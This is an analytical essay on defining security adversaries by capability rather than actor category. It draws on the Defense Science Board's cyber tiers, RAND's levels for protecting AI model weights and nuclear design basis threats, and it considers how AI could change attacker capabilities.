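# Defining security adversaries by capability and resources instead of actor category

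## What it means to define an attacker

In computer security, a threat model describes the attacks a system has to withstand and the people who might carry them out. Engineers write one before they choose passwords, encryption or guards, because each of those measures stops only some attackers. Standards, contracts and government rules often contain a much shorter version, sometimes just a phrase requiring the system to withstand "criminal groups", "insiders" or "nation-states". These phrases are actor categories, which label attackers by who they are. Other documents describe attackers by their budget and headcount, or by the kinds of attack they can carry out. For a long time the choice between these descriptions mattered little, because they tended to fit the same people. AI that can do some of the work of an attack may change which people each description fits.

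### Why "secure" needs an attacker

A lock that stops a teenager will barely slow a locksmith, so whether a door is secure depends on who is trying to get in. Bellovin's *Threat Models* gives "it depends" as the correct answer to most simple security questions. Rescorla's *The Internet Threat Model* uses the example of an office safe that protects confidential papers from a burglar. Even when the safe works perfectly, it does little against someone who has hidden a video camera in the room and can read each paper when its owner takes it out to use. Rescorla concludes that a threat model has to include both the attacks its designers will try to stop and those they will not. Designers who skip that step tend to end in deadlock, trying to counter every threat at once. Internet protocol designers, for instance, usually assume that the computers at either end of a connection have not been compromised,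 so the protocol is not expected to protect against break-ins on those computers.

Cost also forces engineers to choose which threats to defend against. Anderson (2020), in *Who Is the Opponent?*, says that engineers can build some components, such as cryptography, to resist every reasonable adversary. But nobody can protect a whole working system against all possible threats and still get useful work out of it at a reasonable price. He therefore recommends that engineers begin by asking what capabilities and motives their opponents will have, how certain that assessment is, and how it might change over the system's lifetime. A system that stays in service for ten years has to withstand the attackers it will face in its tenth year as well as those it faces now.

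A narrower threat model still leaves difficult work. According to the MIT course notes *what is security?*, a secure system must defend against all possible attacks within the model's scope. An attacker needs only one way in, so a single ability the designers left out may be enough, even if they described the others correctly.

### The basic vocabulary

A threat actor is a person or group that attacks a system or might do so. Risk managers often consider other causes of harm too. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual from the US standards agency, uses "threat source" for anything that could cause harm. It points out that a server can go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Of these sources, only the outside attacker and the malicious administrator have intent, meaning a goal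 they are trying to achieve, and only they will change their approach when a defence blocks them.

Capability is what an attacker can carry out, given skill, tools, people, time, money and access. It often doesn't match intent. A furious former employee may be determined to cause harm but have no ability to do so, while a foreign intelligence agency could probably cripple a small hospital but has no wish to. A tier is one step on a scale that ranks attackers from weak to strong.

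Attackers exploit flaws, usually called vulnerabilities, in a system or in the procedures and controls around it. An exploit is the working code or procedure that turns a flaw into access or control. Most flaws that attackers use are already public, and prompt updating closes them. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the vendor and the wider security community. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that the name refers to the "zero days" that have passed since the vendor found or fixed the problem. Because no fix exists, even customers who update promptly are exposed. Finding a zero-day generally takes far more skill than running an exploit someone else has published, so descriptions of attackers often specify whether they can find one.

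Some attackers reach their target through the products it buys. SecurityWeek defines a software supply chain attack as one in which attackers break into a vendor and tamper with its product before customers receive it. Anderson describes a hardware version, in which American intelligence officers intercepted routers on their way out of the country, added surveillance implants, resealed the boxes with factory seals and sent them on.

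Insiders start with much of the access that outsiders have to gain. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body behind the STIX format for sharing information about attacks, defines an insider as anyone to whom an organisation has extended internal trust. This includes contractors, consultants and temporary workers as well as regular employees, and people who do harm by accident.

### One intruder, three descriptions

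How defenders describe an attacker can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical case, an intruder wants the designs for a medical scanner company's next model. The company's security staff could describe this intruder by identity, as a criminal group that steals designs and sells them to competitors.

The company could instead describe the intruder by resources, meaning what the attacker has to work with. By that description, the intruder is a group of five people who can work full time for four months. They have $80,000, some rented servers and a former contractor's password, and they are in a country whose police will leave them alone.

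The company could instead describe the intruders by capability. They can break in through a flaw within a week of its publication, trick employees into giving up passwords, and move from an ordinary office computer to the server that holds the designs. They cannot find zero-days themselves or tamper with the products of the company's suppliers.

All three descriptions are true of the same five people, and each is useful. The identity helps the police and suggests a motive, because thieves who sell designs would rather stay unnoticed than wreck the network. The resources suggest how long the group can keep trying and whether the designs are worth its trouble. But the capability description is the one an engineer can use to design defenses. It implies that the company must install updates in less than a week and that a password alone must never open the design server. The engineer would have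 had to guess these requirements from the words "criminal group" alone.

If the group then spends $50,000 on a zero-day from a broker, its identity stays the same and its resources shrink on paper. But its capability increases sharply, and the company's careful updating schedule no longer keeps it out.

Some standards already separate an attacker's type, resources and skill. OASIS Open gives analysts one field for the type of threat actor, with twelve types plus "unknown", a second for resource level, from a lone individual up to a government, and a third for sophistication, with seven steps from complete novice to "strategic". It separates resources from sophistication because a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources, while a barely skilled one may have the backing of an organised crime ring. In a footnote, NIST calls an adversary's type "nominal rather than assessable", meaning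 that it is a category with no quantity attached, whereas analysts can assess capability, intent and targeting directly. Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* distinguishes adversaries by their access, resources, expertise and tolerance for risk. An attribute-based definition describes an attacker by properties like these and applies to anyone who has them.

Lists of attacker types remain popular, probably because they are vivid. Shostack (2014) collects several in *Attacker Lists*. One, from 1988, has four characters, starting with Derek, a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs, and ending with the head of a militant cell that gets technical support from a small government. Intel's list has 22 types, including the "irrational individual" and the "legal adversary". Shostack objects that people who start from such a list soon end up arguing about what each character has and can do, such as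 whether a terrorist has a state sponsor and can use government laboratories. An engineer can't choose a control until these questions are settled, and the word "terrorist" doesn't give enough information to settle them.

### Why the name used to be enough

People who wrote "nation-state" in a requirement were reasonably using it as shorthand for the means an attacker had. The shorthand worked fairly well for a long time, because particular kinds of organisation held the scarce resources that a serious attack needed.

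Shostack reprints a scheme that sorts attackers by motive and skill. Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues at Microsoft devised it between 1999 and 2003, using FBI data on cyber-attacks. The "script kiddie" is at the bottom of the skill scale, and follows instructions and runs other people's tools. The "specialist" is at the top, with PhD-level training, a great deal of money and access to source code. The specialist breaks into computers as a job, and few employers could offer that job.

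States also had more labour. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, with a further $2.6 billion for training, and a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These are rough indications, but no criminal gang employs people on that scale. Organisations that had a zero-day also had good reason to keep it secret, because it loses much of its value once the vendor learns of it.

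STIX deliberately describes an attacker's identity, sophistication and resources separately, but it still uses identity to define the top levels of the other two. OASIS Open defines a "nation-state" actor by identity alone, as someone who works for a government or at its direction, and then adds that such actors typically have significant support, training and tools. Because they typically do, the label could serve as shorthand for those capabilities. Even the sophistication scale, which is supposed to measure skill, begins the description of its highest level with the words "State actors", and the highest resource level is simply "government".

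A requirement that a system withstand criminals but not states assumes that states can do more than criminals and that criminals cannot do what states do. If the first assumption fails because a particular state is poor or incompetent, the damage is small. If the second fails, the system is vulnerable to criminals its designers thought it could withstand.

The second assumption did not always hold, even well before AI. Anderson writes that in the early years of online fraud, the same person would steal credit card numbers and use them to buy goods. In the mid-2000s, underground markets let gangs specialize. One gang could write malicious software, another could harvest bank passwords, and others could work out how to turn the proceeds into cash. A gang was no longer limited by the skill of its own members. He adds that spies' tools quite often reach criminals "sooner or later". OASIS Open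 has an actor type for firms that sell attack tools and services and often let the customer choose the target.

Hired experts and leaked tools could add only so much to an attacker's capability, though. An expert has limited time, charges for it, and may turn the work down or talk to the police. A leaked tool does roughly what it did for its previous owner, and only until vendors fix the flaws it depends on. Outside help let some attackers do things usually beyond their tier, but it did not make the tiers meaningless.

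### Skill and labour as a service

AI raises the question of whether those limits still hold. People with no connection to an intelligence agency can buy skill and labour as a service, through AI systems that can write code, search software for flaws and carry out long tasks. Attackers have already used AI in real intrusions. It is unclear how much of a trained team's work a buyer can get this way, how reliably and at what price, and which inputs remain as hard to get as before. An AI subscription does not obviously provide legal protection, an accomplice inside the target's building, or access that took years to prepare.

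If AI can supply only the routine parts of an attack, the old labels remain mostly useful, and defenders mainly have to expect more attacks of familiar kinds. If it can also supply the rare parts, the label "criminal group" will still correctly identify the attacker but will be a poor guide to what the attack looks like.

Companies that develop AI have a particular stake in the answer because capable attackers want their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which is cheap by comparison, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. The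 thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. If the model is good at hacking, stealing it also makes the thief a more capable attacker.

Developers cannot keep a model's weights completely isolated, because customers expect to use the model online at any hour. They have to decide how much protection is enough, which requires specifying the attacker. RAND proposes five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which describe attack operations by their people, skill, time, budget, and any infrastructure or access they start with. It pairs them with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the OC level of the same number. Each OC level has a title suggesting who might belong to it, but RAND tells readers to treat the title as an example and follow the written definition if the two conflict. A developer that protects its weights against "criminal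 groups" without defining the term is relying on an assumption about what such groups can do. If the groups become more capable, that assumption could become false even though the developer's defences and the wording of its policy have not changed.

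## The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranked attackers by what they do with flaws, eleven years before RAND published its five levels. The weakest use flaws that are already public, stronger attackers discover new ones, and the strongest create flaws that were not there before. The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its 24-member task force studied the subject for 18 months. The Pentagon had asked for ways to measure how well military systems would hold up under attack, which depended on who was attacking.

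### Known, discovered and created flaws

The Defense Science Board divides attackers into three classes of two tiers each, from Tier I, the least capable, to Tier VI, the most capable. Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws. Those in Tiers III and IV have the money and expertise to discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws, even in otherwise strongly protected systems.

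These classes are useful because they call for different defences. Updates fix most known flaws, but the owner has to limit the damage an intruder can do with a zero-day. A created flaw may already be in a product when the customer buys it. The Defense Science Board judged that properly executed defences could stop Tiers I and II. For Tiers III and IV, it also wanted the military to plan for the consequences of successful attacks. It thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the United States would also have to deter those attackers.

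The two tiers within each class differ in other ways. Tier I attackers use tools written by other people, while Tier II attackers write their own. Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in having larger, better organised teams.

| Tier | What the attacker does | Who the attacker is, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|
| I | Uses known exploits and malicious code that others developed | No type in the definition |
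| II | Develops tools for publicly known flaws | No type in the definition |
| III | Finds and uses unknown malicious code, hides it deep in the operating system, and steals data to sell | Criminals, by implication |
| IV | Works in well-funded professional teams that discover flaws and develop exploits | Criminal or state actors |
| V | Creates flaws in commercial products during design, manufacture or supply | State actors |
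| VI | Combines computer attacks with all its military and intelligence capabilities, at scale | States |

The Defense Science Board also attaches a "nominal investment" to each tier, meaning roughly what an attacker must spend to operate there. At the time, a ready-made attack toolkit cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the owner had not fixed. The executive summary puts Tiers V and VI in the billions of dollars and describes Tiers III and IV only as "better funded". The billions presumably pay for a standing programme, since altering a single device would cost far less.

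The boundaries between tiers are less clear than the summary suggests. In its chapter on the threat, the Defense Science Board first groups people who write their own tools for public flaws with those who discover new flaws, but its table puts the toolmakers in Tier II, with the users of known flaws. The examples for the bottom two tiers also do not fit naturally on a scale based on software flaws, because both can work by fooling a person. Phishing, in which a stranger emails malicious code to the victim, is a Tier I threat. Spear-phishing, in which the email appears to come from someone the victim knows, is Tier II.

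### Tests and labels

From Tier IV upwards, each definition contains a test of what the attacker can do and a label for who the attacker is. In 2013 the test and the label would usually have applied to the same attackers. The Defense Science Board believed that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had Tier V and VI capabilities. But a private company that planted a hidden weakness in a widely used chip would meet the Tier IV test without fitting the label.

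The Defense Science Board reports that criminals routinely fitted altered card readers to cash machines to steal customers' details. This created a flaw in hardware, which is roughly what the Board reserves for states. But the criminals did it on a small scale and after the machine had reached its owner, which is much easier than tampering with a product in the factory.

The Board's main example of a Tier IV threat is Flame, a virus disclosed in 2012. The Board gave the same tier to the software in a 2008 attack on classified US military networks, which began with an infected flash drive. It reasoned that software as complex as Flame most likely needed a well-funded professional team. That inference was sensible when complex software took a team to write, but it is weaker if a few people can produce similar code with AI.

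### Project GUNMAN

The Defense Science Board chose a Soviet operation from the 1970s and 1980s, which the Americans called Project GUNMAN, as its example for the top of the scale. Soviet intelligence got sixteen bugged IBM Selectric typewriters into US diplomatic buildings, thirteen in Moscow and three in Leningrad. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), the implant sat inside a metal bar in the typewriter and sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the typeball. It then converted each keystroke into a short code and sent the codes by radio to a nearby listening post.

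The typewriters had no such flaw when IBM made them. Soviet officers most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the machines, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the job in half an hour. The implants had taken years to develop, and Maneki describes five generations of them, some powered by batteries and others by mains electricity. The Soviets could switch the implants off remotely when inspectors were in the area, and they hid the transmissions in the frequency band used by their television stations. In 1978 an American technician examined typewriters at the embassy but X-rayed only the motor and power components. He found nothing, because the battery-powered implants had left those parts unchanged.

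The implants went undetected for about eight years. In 1983 the Americans learned that another country had found a Soviet bug in its own embassy, and the NSA set out to replace the electronic equipment in Moscow. By Maneki's account, it sent in about ten tons of equipment and brought out eleven. About 25 people searched the removed equipment six days a week until July 1984, when a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch.

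The Defense Science Board thought a modern equivalent was "very feasible". An attacker could replace the circuit inside a chip's packaging with one that behaved normally until triggered. But a skilled private group able to build such a device would still have to get it into the target building. The Soviets had some of their access because, as the host government, they controlled the customs post and the city around the embassy. At this level, being a state is therefore part of an attacker's capability.

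### What a tier can and cannot tell a defender

The Defense Science Board warns that strong attackers use the lowest-level technique that will achieve their aim, which lets them hide among ordinary attacks and keep their best techniques secret. A defender who finds a Tier I attack has therefore learned only the minimum that the attacker can do.

The Defense Science Board reported that in military exercises, red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, "invariably" got into Defense Department networks with Tier I and II methods. The teams were small, had little time, and used tools that anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. A foreign intelligence service would have had no reason to use a secret flaw against such a network. The network's owner also could not have taken much comfort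 from an attacker's low tier, because the damage an attacker can do also depends on the state of the target.

The Defense Science Board notes that when a state uses an outside group as a proxy, a middle-tier organisation gains access to higher-tier capabilities. It adds that this blurs the distinctions it draws, especially in countries that separate the state from commercial life less strictly than the United States does. The actor label fails in such a case, but the functional test still works because an analyst can put the group in a higher tier for as long as it has the state's help.

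Tier VI differs from Tier V largely in scale. With Tier VI methods and enough time, an attacker could arguably get into almost any target, but each operation is slow and expensive. The Defense Science Board reserves Tier VI for organisations with the money, people and equipment to run many such operations at once. The difference may matter little to a single company, because one successful operation is enough to ruin it, but a defence ministry has thousands of systems to protect. The Board concluded that the United States could not afford to protect all its military systems to the highest standard, and suggested isolating a small part of its forces, perhaps 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds.

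### The Pentagon's later threat tiers

The Pentagon now has another scale for setting security requirements when it buys weapons. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a briefing from the military's Joint Staff, describes five "adversary threat tiers": nascent, limited, moderate, advanced and extreme. The officials responsible for a new system choose the tier they expect it to face. They also rate the system's mission, its dependence on computers and networks, and the harm a compromise would cause. The tier and these ratings together give a risk category, which guides the security requirements.

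Pitcher's version no longer divides the tiers mainly by which flaws attackers can exploit. Even "limited" attackers, one step from the bottom, can exploit unknown flaws, and the "moderate" tier consists of adversaries "at nation-state level". The version names Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and a Chinese group known as APT-41 as examples of "advanced" adversaries, and Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as an example of "extreme" ones.

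There is a good argument for naming specific groups, because US agencies published advisories in 2021 on how these groups operate. An engineer can use them to look up the techniques a system has to withstand and the recommended countermeasures. Officials had previously been more guarded. "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink," Pitcher says in *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*, an article in the defence trade magazine SIGNAL. But the named groups will change their methods, and Pitcher says the descriptions need updating every year. The names are also little help in assessing an unknown group that has learned the same techniques.

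### When discovery becomes cheap

The Defense Science Board drew its tiers as a pyramid that narrows towards the top because it believed that fewer attackers operated at each higher level. Its test for Tiers III and IV is whether an attacker can discover previously unknown flaws. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, the test will remain clear, but more attackers will pass it and the middle of the pyramid will widen.

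The rest of the Tier III and IV descriptions would fit many of the newcomers badly. Someone might use an AI system to find a serious flaw but have no team, little money and only a vague idea of what to do after breaking in. The Defense Science Board grouped the ability to find flaws with funding, organisation and skill at hiding because the same attackers tended to have all four. Defenders would now do better to consider them separately, since a clumsy attacker can still get in through a flaw that has no fix but may not get much further.

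It also becomes harder to say whose capability should determine an attacker's tier. The Defense Science Board defines Tier I attackers as people who rely on others for their malicious code. A person who has an AI system find a flaw and write the exploit also relies on outside help, but the flaw is new, as in Tier III. The thieves who bought a zero-day to get at the medical scanner designs didn't discover the flaw themselves either. In both cases, the target has to defend against a previously unknown flaw. For writing a security requirement, it therefore makes more sense to classify attackers by the flaws they can use, whoever or whatever found them.

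Being able to find weaknesses easily does much less to help an attacker reach Tier V or VI by the GUNMAN route, which depended on getting altered typewriters into an embassy.

The Defense Science Board's defensive strategy faces a larger problem. The Board expected deterrence to keep working only because the top tiers contained a few states with a great deal to lose, and because the United States was confident it could identify whoever launched a catastrophic attack. Small groups that exploit newly discovered flaws may be hard to identify and have little to lose. Installing updates promptly won't stop them either. Organisations that had prepared only for Tiers I and II would have to plan for break-ins they cannot prevent, as the Board advised the military to do against Tiers III and IV.

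## The design basis threat in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators describe a single adversary in detail and require plant operators to protect against it, whereas the Defense Science Board sorted attackers into tiers. Regulators call this description a design basis threat. The term comes from engineering, where a structure's design basis includes such things as the strongest earthquake it has to survive. Officials assemble the adversary's attributes from intelligence about many groups, so it need not match any of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979, and companies have to pay for the defences these imply.

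### Building one adversary from many

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, published its current method for assessing threats in 2021 in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. A government first decides which agencies will do the work. Those agencies then write a national threat assessment, using information from intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces and plant operators. They judge how far to trust each source. They also consider capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, because defences built only for known threats may fail against later ones.

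The IAEA lists twenty attributes to consider for each potential adversary. Some are easy to count or inspect, such as group size, weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles and funding. Others concern behaviour, including persistence, willingness to die, skill at planning, and a preference for stealth, deception or force. The list also covers knowledge of the site, local supporters and help from insiders. A separate entry on computer skills includes knowledge of industrial control systems and the ability to hide an attack's origin.

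Officials next screen out adversaries who could not cause a serious release of radiation or steal dangerous material. They must not exclude a group on the grounds that the plant's existing defences would stop it, because the operator could later remove those defences if nothing in the design basis threat required them. Officials may also exclude a group that has neither the motive nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA urges caution if the group is highly capable, because the evidence about its motives may be weak. They record the reason for each exclusion so they can reconsider it if new information arrives.

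Officials sort the remaining adversaries into types. A type can have a label such as "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but its attributes define it, much as the written definitions take priority over the titles in RAND's scale. The attributes must also be plausible together, so officials should not give one adversary the size of the largest group, the weapons of another and the technical skill of a third unless a real attacker could have all three.

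Officials consider policy only after this. They may specify a stronger adversary to allow for gaps in the intelligence or to keep the defences adequate for a few years. They may specify a weaker one if the extra protection would cost society more than it is worth, for instance compared with protecting a chemical plant that could cause similar harm. They then adjust the description to the site, invite comments and issue it. The IAEA suggests reviewing it every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an attack anywhere significantly changes the threat.

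### Who sees the description

Operators receive the design basis threat and work out for themselves how the adversary it describes might attack their plant. They design defences against those scenarios and submit a security plan, which the regulator evaluates. This requires expertise from both operators and the regulator, but it lets operators fit the defences to the site.

A representative threat statement describes the threat to a whole class of materials or facilities more simply than a design basis threat does. The regulator typically keeps it, works out the attack scenarios itself, and gives operators a list of measures to install. The IAEA suggests this approach where an attack would do less damage. It recommends that governments consider a design basis threat for theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and for sabotage that could release a lot of radiation.

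Like the simpler approach, many computer security rules require particular controls without describing the attacker those controls are meant to stop. A company can follow such rules with little expertise, but if attackers improve, it can't easily tell which of its controls are no longer enough.

### What the American rule makes public

The public American description of design basis threats is in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, part of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. It contains one threat for sabotage and another for theft of material that could go into a weapon, and the adversaries in the two are almost identical.

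| Attribute | What the public rule includes | Detail missing from the public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and tactics | Groups or individuals using force, stealth or deception, at one or several entry points | How many attackers |
| Training and commitment | Military skills, knowledge of what to attack, willingness to kill or die | How much training |
| Weapons and explosives | Hand-held automatic weapons and hand-carried explosives | Full list of weapons, amount of explosives |
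| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles, including vehicle bombs | Size of the bombs |
| Insider help | Information, active assistance or both | How many insiders, and in what jobs |
| Cyber skills | Only the words "A cyber attack" | Skills, tools and access |

The NRC added the multiple groups and entry points in 2007, after Congress ordered it to revise the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that specific details are in separate documents that the public cannot see. The NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* likewise explains that the agency put detailed requirements on computer attacks in security orders to operators instead of the published regulations because they were sensitive.

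Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the guards are ready for, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the assumed adversary is realistic. The best public account of how the NRC chose the details is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined the revision that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

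NRC staff based the number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells around the world. They considered a larger number but rejected it, partly because authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it attacked. For weapons, they looked at how often terrorists had used each one, how easy it was to buy, and whether it had appeared in stable countries or only in civil wars. They had little direct evidence because terrorists had rarely attacked anything like a nuclear plant.

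Much of the result therefore depended on judgement. The US Department of Energy, which has its own design basis threats for its nuclear sites, used similar intelligence to decide on the number of attackers. But GAO found that the department's design basis threat for comparable sites included several weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not.

### Testing plants with mock attackers

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages an attack and the plant's guards try to stop it. The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would cause a release of radiation. At the time of GAO's review, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days, with lasers simulating gunfire. The guards had to keep the attackers from disabling vital equipment. They did not have to defeat the attackers, which might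 have required tactics that private guards cannot legally use.

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that mock attackers achieved their aim at 27 of those tested, even though the plants had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that about 5 to 10 percent of plants have failed each year since 2005, when Congress required tests every three years. Inspectors would probably have missed many of these weaknesses if they had only read the security plans.

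GAO staff who watched three inspections saw lapses that could have tipped off the guards about the coming mock attack. At one plant, some of the exercise monitors were volunteers with no security background, and the NRC had to schedule another inspection because the exercises were inconclusive. Even in a well-run exercise, the mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant that passes has shown only that it can handle an attack of roughly that kind. By 2006 the NRC had approved a harder exercise, but it was voluntary and open only to plants that clearly won the first two rounds.

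In April 2026 the NRC voted to stop leading these exercises by 2028. Operators will run them while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told the magazine that the agency would still choose the target. He also said operators' knowledge of their plants would make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which Groom expects will encourage both sides to focus on learning.

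Lyman compares the change to a pre-2001 industry proposal that the then leader of the NRC's testing team dismissed as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Operators will have more influence over tests of their own defences, and without a pass or fail label it will be harder to compare plants or notice a decline, though Groom may be right that people learn more when they aren't graded.

### The enemy of the United States

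The American rules still use one actor category. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), 10 CFR 50.13, exempts plants from having design features or other measures specifically to protect against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The exclusion predates the NRC and is about a decade older than the first design basis threat for power plants. NRC officials told GAO that it was meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

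A foreign commando team with the same numbers, weapons and skills as the adversary in the design basis threat would face the same defences as a terrorist group, so labelling it an enemy makes no difference to the guards. The exclusion of enemy attacks matters when the attackers have greater capabilities than that adversary. Regulators therefore have to decide which capabilities belong to an enemy, and in practice they have applied the enemy label to weapons.

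During the 2003 revision, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argued that certain weapons and a larger vehicle bomb were typical of an enemy of the United States. One NRC commissioner later gave the same reason for removing two weapons from the threat description. NRC staff had reported that one of them had turned up in hidden caches in the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. GAO found that the commissioners had never agreed on a definition of "enemy". They did not use the exclusion for enemies to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, although its words "other person" could arguably have covered the group.

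Operators' duty to defend against attack needs some limit, because a power company cannot run an air defence system and a government would not want hundreds of private guards armed for war. The IAEA divides responsibility by the adversary's capability. The government sets a threshold and is mainly responsible for adversaries above it, while operators are mainly responsible for those below it. Nobody has to establish who the attackers are or who sent them to decide who is responsible for stopping them.

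Someone still has to prepare for attacks above the threshold. According to Lyman, the NRC has never required plants to defend against jets or drones. It requires them to use readily available measures to limit the damage from an air attack, and it works with the Federal Aviation Administration to prevent one. But when GAO examined force-on-force exercises, they did not directly test the police or other outside agencies, so a plant could pass without anyone learning whether government help would arrive in time.

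The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) now lets operators of some future plants rely on police or other outside responders even for an attack within the design basis threat, if they choose this set of rules. The plant must be able to delay the attackers until help arrives, and the operator needs a fallback in case it doesn't. The operator must also include the police in its performance evaluations, which partly addresses the older gap in testing.

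### When operators cannot afford the adversary

The main criticism of the design basis threat is that regulators can weaken the assumed adversary until operators can afford to stop it. The NRC sent a draft of its revised design basis threat to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that defending against one particular weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff.

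NRC staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons it had objected to. They kept the violent insider, but the commissioners added that operators could make such an insider less likely by checking employees' backgrounds and monitoring them. The commissioners also removed the two weapons that one commissioner associated with an enemy, and reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry.

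The NRC attributed these changes to further analysis of the intelligence and a judgement about which defences were reasonable, and denied that it had made them because of the industry's objections. Staff had explained, for example, that terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft. The NRC said it had consulted the industry before finishing its threat analysis because it wanted to move quickly after September 11, and that it had since returned to completing the analysis first.

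GAO considered the process generally logical and did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. But it noted that staff had adopted revisions the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. Staff may have honestly reconsidered the same evidence, but outsiders could not easily tell, because the people interpreting the intelligence were also hearing about the cost of their conclusions. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, testifying to Congress that the industry's influence was inappropriate.

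GAO recommended that a different office handle comments from the industry, and the NRC later told GAO that another branch would evaluate them first. GAO also asked for explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC objected that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion and that their written votes already explained their decisions. This reply was weak because the commissioners had applied different criteria in their votes, and the memorandum recording the decision contained no reason for removing the two weapons.

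Cost is a legitimate consideration, and the IAEA's method allows for it. In the votes on a later revision, the NRC described the design basis threat as the set of adversary features against which private forces "should reasonably" have to defend. The design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about who should pay for which defenses, and it is misleading to read it as a forecast of the likely attack. The safest practice is to write down the threat assessment before anyone discusses cost, and then record each capability that officials remove and why, so the government can see which attacks it will have to handle itself.

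### Adapting the method to computer attacks

The IAEA provides a model design basis threat with blanks for officials to fill in. They enter the type and quantity of explosives in the physical section and the number of attackers in a common section. The cyber section has no unit for measuring skill, and officials enter categories there: whether the attackers use standard software, malware or tools they developed themselves, what kinds of system they understand, and whether they can tamper with suppliers. The IAEA thinks a cyber-attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, but it could disable alarms or create false access passes for armed intruders.

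In 2020, Li, Rowland and Hewes proposed a more specific scale in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*. They intended it as a step towards a design basis threat for computer attacks on the instrumentation and control systems that run a plant. They base the scale on what the attacker knows and object to labels such as "script kiddie" and "nation-state", which they say reinforce preconceptions about an attacker's motives and resources.

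Attackers at the lowest level understand ordinary computers and networks, and would most likely make a control system fail. Those at the next level also understand industrial control equipment and can make it behave abnormally. Attackers at the highest level know the plant's physical process, including its normal operating limits and safety features, and could hide their actions from the plant's operators. Li and colleagues assume that only this last group could cause an unacceptable release of radiation. They support the scale with worked examples but do not test it against a record of real attacks.

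Li and colleagues also explain why headcount and commitment can be misleading measures of a threat. An older threat matrix from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ranks attackers partly by how many people they have and how long they can keep working. Ready-made attack toolkits reduce the skill and time an attacker needs, so a small group could do things that the matrix associates with a much larger one. Li and colleagues regard knowledge of the physical process as the remaining barrier. That knowledge varies from plant to plant, so a general-purpose tool may not supply it, but an intruder might steal it or get it from an insider.

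Much of the nuclear method would work for computer systems. A company could describe its attacker by attributes, ignore its existing defences when deciding which attackers to plan for, and hire a team to test its systems using only the capabilities in that description. It could also agree with the government on who is responsible for defending against stronger attackers.

Limits on the number of attackers are harder to apply to software attacks. Each extra person in an armed assault needs training and equipment and adds to the risk of discovery, so the NRC could justify an upper limit on the size of the group. The same group also cannot attack two distant plants at once. But a program written by one skilled person can be copied at almost no cost and used by many attackers against many targets.

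Copying also weakens the rule that an adversary's attributes must form a believable combination. Officials judge what is believable largely from past attackers, and those with advanced computer skills have often had money and a team. If AI gives those skills to a person working alone, officials could reject a realistic adversary because they have never seen one like it. Lyman lists cyber-attacks aided by AI among the growing threats to nuclear plants, but does not estimate how much AI adds to the threat.

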